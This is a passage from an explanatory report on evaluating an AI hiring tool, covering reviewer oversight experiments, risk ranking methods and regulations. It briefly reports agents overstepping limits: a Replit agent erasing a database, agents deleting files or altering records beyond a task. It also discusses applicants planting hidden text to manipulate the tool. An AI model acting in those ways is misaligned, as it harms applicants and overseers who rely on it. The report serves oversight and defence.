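| One reviewer checks all 1,000 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| The same reviewer uses the best possible threshold | 6 | 3 | 47 |
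| The reviewer checks only 150 flagged cases, 30 of them wrong | 18 | 12 | 44 |
| A second person confirms or rejects each overruling | 24 | 19 | 45 |

The third row assumes that the reviewer's suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations. A reviewer with the same ability to tell them apart does best by overruling only in the most glaring cases, which still removes only three errors on balance. Telling reviewers to be more careful about overruling would therefore achieve little.

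In the fourth row, the rates stay at the original 60% and 10%, but people review only flagged applications. One in five of these is wrong instead of one in 20, so the tolerable rate of wrongful overruling rises to 15%. Sterz and colleagues likewise suggest preselecting the outputs that people review. The flag could mark applications whose result changes when the tool runs again, but it would have to be good at finding errors, and the 20 wrong recommendations it missed would get no review. In the last row, the second person judges 80% of the 125 disputed cases correctly, independently of the first. Two recruiters who share a prejudice would not do as well.

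Every error has equal weight in these totals. If accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as overruling a right one, even the single reviewer in the second row is worth having. The employer should decide on that ratio before it sees the results.

For any high-risk system, Walter proposes comparing the outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed without intervention. To do this, the employer has to save each of the tool's recommendations before a recruiter changes it. An independent panel then judges both versions. With only 50 wrong recommendations, a measured detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test may need more applications or some deliberately planted errors.

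The panel should also count the 95 wrongful overrulings by group. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants, so if recruiters treated similar cases alike, it would probably account for about 19 of them. If it accounted for 40, the recruiters might be adding a bias that testing the tool alone could not reveal.

Feedback about past decisions may improve a reviewer's judgement more than explanations do. Walter describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people to recognise a biased algorithm but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback about past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. A panel could provide a substitute by judging a sample of recruiters' decisions each month.

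### Professionals who mostly went their own way

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. The 1,411 participants worked in personnel departments or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

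About a third of the professionals decided without AI help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, and which favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, but they didn't follow either one often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), which summarises the project, likewise reports that the overseers "largely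 ignored AI advice", and did so in line with their own discriminatory preferences.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The advice had only a weak influence on each decision, but that was enough to reverse the gender bias despite the warning.

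Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest a reason that better training in statistics would not address. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. An employer that wants recruiters to correct a skewed shortlist therefore has to tell them so in writing and say what to look for.

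### Participants who copied the bias

An experiment led from the University of Washington had very different results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 US adults, recruited online, screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each task, the participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could see which group got the majority.

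Participants did the first task without advice. In the next three, they saw recommendations that Wilson and colleagues had constructed with different amounts of racial bias. The table gives the results for well-paid occupations. The last column shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants choosing a White majority |
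|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and went along with severe bias about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. For low-paid jobs, they went along with severe bias about 85% of the time. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the 1,526 tasks analysed did not include any in which the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate.

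Participants who disliked the tool's advice were only partly protected from its influence. When the recommendations for well-paid jobs severely favoured the other group over White candidates, participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without advice. An employer therefore can't rely on recruiters' statements that they take little notice of the tool.

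Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened the résumés, and others took it afterwards. Choices that went against the usual stereotypes were about 13% more common when the test came first, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. Such a test might be worth trying, but its effect is too uncertain for it to count as a safeguard.

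### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied real recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy and contact them. Since 2023, Jobindex has first shown recruiters a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI model, which they can use or skip. It hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters.

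The data cover 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be chosen.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI model alone (its top candidates, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations, in total | 0.85 |
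| – candidates they took from the AI model's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found afterwards by searching | 0.88 |

People and AI together produced the most balanced lists. Recruiters also seemed to correct the imbalance as they looked more closely. When they used the recommendations, the ratio was 0.73 among candidates they saw in the results, 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted.

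However, recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, often based on its difficulty and industry, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. The figures suggest they did. The model's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the 37,070 jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where recruiters skipped it. That difference of about 0.03 arose before recruiters chose any candidates, and the combined method's advantage over recruiters alone is only 0.04, so most of the advantage could come from the mix of jobs.

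The comparison between the model and the recruiters who reviewed its list is more reliable, because it covers the same jobs. But the ratio still compares all women in the database with all men, whatever their qualifications, so it can't show whether a more balanced list was also more accurate. Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired, though candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to respond positively.

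### Why the three studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Wilson and colleagues made the four serious candidates equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. Their result shows how easily advice can decide a close choice. In the Commission's experiment, applicants differed in education, income, age and interview score, and the professionals had their own reasons to prefer one. The two figures, 55% for following a grade and 90% for choosing a majority, are also not directly comparable.

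The studies also prepared participants differently. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals to state their preferences before they saw any advice, showed them the AI model's preferences in the same format, and warned those with the generic model about discrimination. Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study and set a time limit. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people judge more independently if they form an opinion before they see a system's output. The difference in results is consistent with this, but the studies varied in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

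Unlike participants in either experiment, recruiters at Jobindex could look beyond the candidates in front of them, and they found their most balanced group of candidates that way. The employer's recruiters see only a shortlist, so their situation is closer to that of the participants in Washington. Letting them search the rejected applications would be an easy change to test.

In both experiments, biased advice shifted the overall results towards the groups it favoured, whether people nearly always followed it or did so only slightly more often than chance. The employer should therefore measure selection rates after the recruiters' decisions as well as before them. A trial could randomly assign vacancies to recruiters with and without the tool, which would avoid the main weakness of the Danish study.

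### Oversight of agents that act

An agent can send a message or change a record by itself, whereas a recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it. The overseer therefore has to judge an agent's actions as well as its answers, often while the agent is still working.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents to write software. They found that developers oversee agents in four ways, and do much of this work before the agent has done anything wrong: they set limits before giving the agent a task, work out a plan with it, watch it as it runs, and review the result afterwards.

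The 17 developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight of their agents. Reviewing an agent's code was difficult, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky because software can pass its tests and still not work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 were experienced users, and the researchers expect people who know less about agents to have more trouble.

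Many agents ask for permission before an important action. To test whether people read these requests, the team can plant some that a careful person would refuse. The approval rate alone isn't enough, since a careful person might approve 95% of requests if 95% were harmless. Suppose the employer's tool could also send invitations and update applicants' records, and a recruiter received 400 requests in a trial, 20 of them plainly wrong. If the recruiter approved 17 of the 20, typically within two seconds, the approval step would be a formality. The recruiter might pay more attention to each request if the tool asked less often, and only about actions that are hard to reverse. The team could check this by repeating the trial.

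Stopping an agent is also more complicated than stopping a ranking. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user does the work directly. For both, it matters what happens to actions already under way. If the recruiter interrupts the agent after it has sent 30 of 60 invitations, an immediate halt leaves half the group waiting, but letting the agent finish the step might invite 30 more of the wrong people. The team should decide in advance which is safer, then interrupt the agent at several points in a trial and check that the records show exactly what it has done.

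Some mistakes by agents cannot be reversed. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite cases such as deleted files and a database erased by an agent from the software company Replit. They also warn that an agent can produce the right result in the wrong way. A recruiter who checks only whether the invitations went out could miss that the agent had changed applicants' records. People have to notice a problem before they can stop the system, so the drill should measure how long detection takes as well as how long the system takes to halt.

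The employer can test whether an agent respects its limits by running it in a closed copy of the employer's systems, with invented applicants and no connection to real websites or email. The team gives the agent tasks it can't complete without breaking a stated limit, such as opening a file it has no permission to read. The team then records whether the agent stops and reports the problem, whether the overseer notices if it doesn't, and how much of the damage people can reverse. If the agent sometimes ignores the limit, the employer should remove its technical ability to cross it instead of relying on the instruction or on a recruiter to notice.

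## How are the risks compared and ranked?

By this stage the employer has very different kinds of findings: an error rate with a wide interval, a count of failed attacks, a misuse whose probability nobody can estimate, and a tool that takes four hours to stop. It can't deal with them all at once, so it needs a way to decide which matter most.

### The usual grid and its faults

Most teams use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a score, such as the product of the two ratings in the UK toolkit. A matrix is quick to fill in and helps people from different departments debate the risks, but the ranking it produces is often wrong.

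Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Much of this problem comes from grouping likelihood and severity into bands. Suppose likelihood band 2 runs from 1% to 10% and band 3 from 10% to 50%, while severity band 2 covers harm to between 10 and 99 people. The three risks below are invented.

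| Risk | Chance in a year | People harmed | Score | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9% | 90 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8.1 |
| Y | 11% | 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.3 |
| Z | 49% | 95 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 46.6 |

Y scores higher than X, although X's expected harm is six times as large. Y and Z tie, although Z's expected harm is 35 times as large as Y's. Cox calls this second fault "range compression". In an illustration, Khlaaf rates the likelihood of biased output from a language model as "occasional", a band that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. For a tool that reads 10,000 applications a year, that band covers anything from 10 to 1,000 cases.

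Multiplying the ratings adds another error, because they give only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, compares this to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. Suppose one risk has likelihood 5 and severity 2, which gives 10, and another has likelihood 2 and severity 4, which gives 8. If the team had numbered the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the levels would be in the same order, but the scores would be 10 and 16, so the second risk would rank higher.

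Cox found that grids can be "worse than useless" when the likelier risks are also the milder ones. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and a simple grid counts any value above 0.5 as high. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 has one high value, so the grid rates it medium. A risk with 0.375 for both has no high value, so the grid rates it low. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.09 for the first risk and 0.14 for the second, so the second is larger. The grid misranks every such pair, so choosing at random would do better. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), mixtures of frequent, mild risks and rare, severe ones are quite common. The hiring tool has this mixture. Applicants plant text every month, but each success displaces only one person, while a misuse of staff files might happen once in several years and cause 20 people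 to lose their jobs.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the bands with real quantities and probability distributions. For the hiring tool, a natural quantity is the number of people wrongly denied an interview or job in a year, estimated as a range.

### Why the three risks don't fit one scale

This approach works best for bias, because a gap measured on past applications is a reasonable estimate of next year's gap if the tool and the applicants stay much the same.

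The rate of successful attacks is less stable because attackers respond to what works. If one planted text gets its author an interview and the author posts it online, the number of attempts and the success rate could both rise. The employer can expect one successful attack from 100 attempts at a 1% success rate, but 25 from 500 attempts at 5%. A better defence could lower both the number of attempts and the success rate.

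Weak oversight mostly does harm by making other failures last longer or reach more people:

people harmed = wrong decisions per week × share that reviewers miss × weeks until someone corrects the tool

Suppose a skewed ranking wrongly rejects 60 people a year and the reviewers catch none of these errors. About five people lose out if someone corrects the tool after four weeks, compared with all 60 if nobody corrects it that year. The team should therefore include oversight as a factor in the other rows of the register, because scoring it separately and adding that score to the rest would count the same harm twice.

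### Modelling a risk as a chain of events

A more ambitious alternative to the grid comes from nuclear power and aviation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt it to AI, and a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to hacking. The method has six steps:

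1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The hacking study has nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by states.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each necessary stage.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, from incident records, case studies and expert review.
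4. Choose a measurable indicator of what an AI model can do. The study used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, combine them, and repeat this many times to get a range for the total.

For hacking, the calculation is:

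expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Good numbers for step 5 are hard to get. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values.

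Expected damage was higher with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that the fall was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. For the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think the results can help set priorities.

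*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports criticisms from a workshop of 22 experts. Murray, who builds such models, is a co-author. Jackson and colleagues argue that developers ask for expert opinion partly because existing tests don't measure what is needed for a risk model. Most models also treat their factors as independent, although a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. With ten factors, there are 45 pairs that might be related. Because every model leaves out some scenarios, its total may be only a lower bound.

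The most serious objection to modeling catastrophes is that nobody can check the models against events that haven't happened. Hacking has decades of incident data, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biological attacks have no comparable record, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred.

Asking more experts doesn't settle the ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close to rank meaningfully. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when the experts named the risks that worried them most. The ranking depended heavily on how the question was asked and which experts answered it.

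Murray and colleagues reply that a number, unlike a word such as "significant", can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone has to revise the model. They also tested a reviewer by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot altered values, not that the original values were right. Jackson and colleagues offer a more modest defence, noting that two models may disagree widely about total damage and still agree on which measures would reduce it most.

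Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for bias. It suits the planted-text problem much better, and there the employer can measure the chance of success by experiment, an advantage that Murray and colleagues lacked.

### From a limited test to a year of use

A failure that occurs once in 5,000 applications will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but the employer should expect about two a year among its 10,000 applications. One remedy is to test on a larger number of ordinary cases. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take conversations from real use and have a new model write the next reply. The employer could similarly run last year's applications through a new version of its tool. This gives a better estimate of everyday failure rates than most safety tests, which use prompts chosen to be difficult.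 But the method becomes imprecise when failures are rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test hasn't yet produced. A single run shows only whether the model failed that time, but each input has some probability, perhaps a tiny one, of causing a failure whenever it is run. They estimate this probability for a few hundred inputs and look at the highest values. As the number of inputs grows, the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way. With each tenfold increase in inputs, its negative logarithm shrinks by about the same factor each time.

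In this invented example, the failure is that the tool mixes up two applicants' details. The first two rows are measurements, and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of applications | Highest chance of failure for any one of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Between the first two rows, the number of zeros falls from six to four, or by a third. Cutting it by a third again gives about 2.667, and 10 to the power of 2.667 is roughly 460. To find the chance of at least one failure in a year, the assessor combines the probabilities for all the applications:

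1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to forecast the risk for 90,000 inputs, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not two failures a year from ten. The forecasts rely on only the ten highest values in the test, so an unlucky sample can distort them.

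Measuring such small probabilities by repetition takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes collecting responses from a deliberately unsafe model instead and reweighting them to match the model under test. This method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. An employer that only rents a model would probably need the provider to do this.

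Jones and colleagues assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, and they did not study attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for the system. Their method could help with accidental mix-ups, but it can't predict how often someone will write a more effective planted text or upload staff files.

### Ranking the hiring tool's findings

Group B sends 2,000 applications a year, about 600 of them from qualified people. The test found no gap in true positive rates, but it could have missed one of about ten percentage points. With a gap of that size, the tool would wrongly reject about 60 more qualified people in group B each year.

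Suppose the provider has improved the tool and none of 300 new attempts to attack it with planted text succeeds. The true success rate is then probably no more than 1%, so the year's 100 attempts should produce at most about one success. The earlier case of a department head who uses the tool to choose 20 people for dismissal shows how severe diversion could be, but no test measures how likely it is.

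| Finding | Measured harm | Plausible bad year | Can the employer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against group B | No gap | 60 qualified people rejected | Yes, until it fills the jobs |
| Planted text | No successes | About 1 person displaced | Yes, until it fills the job |
| Diversion to dismissals | Not measured | 20 people dismissed on a meaningless score | Rarely |
| Slow stop | 4 hours | 200 more applications ranked after someone raises the alarm | Partly |

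Bias and planted text both have a measured harm of zero, but the bias result is more uncertain, and the worst plausible harm from bias is 60 times as large. That figure exaggerates the difference, because a gap of ten points is much less likely than a gap of two. If the employer had no view about the gap before the test, it can average the harm over all the gaps that fit the result, counting a gap in group B's favour as no harm to group B. The average is about 13 people a year, still far more than for planted text.

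Reversibility and severity are reasons to rank diversion higher. The employer can still invite someone it wrongly rejected last week, but it can seldom undo the harm of a dismissal. Suppose it decides, after talking to staff and applicants, that losing a job is as bad as losing five interviews. The 20 dismissals then count as 100 lost interviews, and diversion outranks the average estimate for bias if the chance of diversion in a given year is above 13%. An employer that plans job cuts should therefore deal with diversion first, while others can start with bias. Planted text comes third in both cases, as long as the tool can only rank people.

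If the team counted only harm to the employer, planted text might rank above bias. A weak candidate who cheats their way into a job costs the company money, while screening out a qualified person costs it little as long as other good people apply. Saeri and colleagues found a similar split across AI risks in general. The experts considered users and affected members of the public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments. The number of people harmed also doesn't show how concentrated the harm is. Sixty people are 10% of the qualified applicants in group B, but would be only 1.5% of those in group A.

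The slow stop has no rank of its own, because its effect depends on which failure the employer is trying to stop.

### When one risk changes another

Listing risks in separate rows suggests that they are independent, which can make the total look too small. For example, an average detection rate can hide how many errors remain when reviewers have the same bias as the tool. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 60 people because of career gaps. If the recruiters who read rejected applications catch 60% of these errors, as they usually do for the tool's errors overall, 24 people should remain wrongly rejected. But if the recruiters also distrust career gaps, they might catch only 20%, which would leave 48.

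In both the experiment by Wilson and colleagues and the American health programme, human reviewers left most of the bias uncorrected. An assessor who counted human review as an independent safeguard would therefore have badly overestimated its value.

A control for one risk can also increase another. Suppose the employer installs a filter that rejects any application that seems to contain planted text. The filter wrongly flags 0.5% of group A and 1.5% of group B, perhaps because more people in group B use a template with hidden formatting. It would wrongly reject 40 people in group A and 30 in group B. At the usual rates, 29 of these 70 people would be qualified, and the tool would have shortlisted about 23 of them. The employer would lose about 23 qualified candidates to prevent roughly one successful attack.

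The evidence for this second interaction is weaker because Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the regional gap in their detector's flags. There is little research on interactions in general, and an employer would have to measure its own filter's errors separately for each group.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A ranking shows what to deal with first, but not when to stop. There are three common standards for that.

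A **fixed threshold** sets a limit in advance. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The argument for a threshold is that everyone knows the limit beforehand and a company can't relax it when a product turns out worse than expected. But a threshold works only if someone can measure the risk well enough. If the employer allowed a gap of at most five points between the groups, it would need about 490 qualified people from each group to get the margin of error down to five points, and Group B has only about 600 a year. Jackson and colleagues see a similar problem with AI catastrophes, since enforcing a threshold requires a cautious upper estimate and current models tend to produce lower ones.

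**Comparison with the present process** is necessary because recruiters also overlook good people. Rejecting an imperfect tool doesn't remove that risk, and may leave the employer with a worse process. But a tool that is better on average can still be worse for one group. Suppose recruiters working alone find 70% of qualified people in both groups, while the tool finds 80% in group A and 65% in group B. The tool would find 370 more qualified people a year in total, but 30 fewer in group B. The employer should therefore make the comparison for each group, which requires measuring how its recruiters perform now. Many employers have never done this.

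The third standard, familiar from British safety law, is to make the risk **as low as reasonably practicable**. The organisation has to keep reducing a risk until the expense or effort of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. The rationale is that a company shouldn't leave a cheap remedy unused merely because it has met a target or beaten the old process. In the running example, the tool rejects about 5,800 applications a year, including 920 from qualified people. At three minutes each, recruiters could read all the rejected applications in about 290 hours. If they recovered 60% of the qualified people, each one would take about half an hour of work, which doesn't seem disproportionate. The standard's weakness is that the company usually estimates the costs itself and has an interest in making them look high.

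The standards can be combined. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal by Touzet and colleagues to require firm guarantees against unacceptable events and use probabilities for everything else. The employer could do something similar by ruling out any use of the tool for dismissals, requiring it to do at least as well as the recruiters for each group, and then continuing to reduce the remaining errors as long as the cost is reasonable.

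## How do the risks decide which controls are needed before release?

The employer can use a ranking to decide which risks to deal with first, but still has to choose a control for each one, show that it works, and decide who may accept the risk that remains. Several governments have written rules for this, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the organisation's judgement.

### The order of preference in the EU's AI Act

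Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks in the order usual in safety engineering. They must first eliminate or reduce each risk by design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards against the rest, and finally inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them.

The best control against planted text would be to redesign the tool so that it reads only what a person can see on the page. A detector for hidden text is a safeguard, and a warning in the recruiters' manual is information. Unlike the redesign, the warning helps only if each recruiter remembers it, even when tired.

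Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It doesn't say how large a gap between groups, or how high an attack success rate, would be too much. Three other articles add duties for the provider:

- **Data (Article 10):** The data used to train and test the model must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine them for bias.
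- **Oversight (Article 14):** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.
- **Accuracy and security (Article 15):** The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs, for example by poisoning the training data or designing inputs that mislead the model.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The European Union's stated reasons for amending the Act include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for checking compliance. The regulation also contains the Article 4a permission to use sensitive data in bias tests, and it weakened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had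 to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### Canada's scoring method

Canada's federal government uses a formula to decide how strict the requirements should be. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the current version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments answer them at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers match the system they built.

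The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the points from the risk questions to get the raw impact score. The maximum is 169, of which 55 points are for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision.
2. Add the points from the mitigation questions. The maximum is 77, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy.
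3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, subtract 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, subtract nothing.
4. Express the result as a percentage of the maximum and find the impact level.

| Level | Score | Impact | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Not required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Required |
| III | 51–75% | High | Required |
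| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Required |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the peer-review rule. Human involvement also depends on the level. As of 2024, the directive required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and required Treasury Board approval for Level IV systems. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers before development, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

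An assessment made with an older version shows how few controls the lowest level requires. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a system that helps officials process claims a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low to reduce the impact score. This placed the system at Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to the people affected.

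The directive doesn't bind private employers, but anyone may reuse the questionnaire. Suppose the hiring tool has a raw impact score of 95, or 56%, and a mitigation score of 60. That mitigation score is too low to earn a deduction, so the tool is at Level III. With two more mitigation points, it would get a 15% deduction, lowering its impact score to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. Under the 2024 rules, this change would have removed the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

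Another weakness of the formula is that a team could skip consultation and still qualify for the deduction, because the remaining mitigation questions are worth 67 of the 77 points. The instructions also tell teams to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. This is cautious for mitigation questions but not for risk questions, because an employer that knew nothing about its supplier's training data could get a lower risk score than one that had found a problem.

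In its favour, the method is public, and a department can't simply declare its own system low-risk. Carrying out the required measures doesn't lower the system's risk level. A department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

### More discretion, minimum lists and capability thresholds

The UK government's toolkit leaves far more of the decision to the team. After comparing a risk's score with the organisation's risk appetite, the team chooses to avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Two departments with identical scores could therefore adopt different controls. Transferring a risk does little for the people affected. If the employer's contract made the provider liable for discrimination, the employer might save money, but a wrongly rejected applicant would still lose the interview. The toolkit also recommends preparing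 a response plan in case the harm still occurs, which it says teams often overlook.

American federal agencies sort AI systems into two categories rather than four levels. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. All high-impact systems need the same minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet a requirement must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not cover private employers.

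Developers of the most capable models also set thresholds, but base them on what a model can do rather than on a particular use. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability if it could increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, for example by helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying the model. At "Critical" capability, where a model could create new routes to such harm, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

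When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model had reached the capability threshold for its stricter protections, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. Canada's rule for unknown risks takes the opposite approach. Capability thresholds concern catastrophes, however, and a model below all of them could still treat job applicants unfairly.

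### A threshold as a control: police facial recognition

British police use software to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but loses some true ones.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The laboratory searched for 401 people in a database of about 180,000 photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. The database contained another picture of the person in 3,513 searches but not in the other 3,914, so anyone the software returned in those 3,914 was a false match. The last five columns show the share of these 3,914 searches that produced a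 false match, by the group of the person searched for.

| Threshold | True matches found | False: everyone | False: White | False: Asian | False: Black | False: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
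| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

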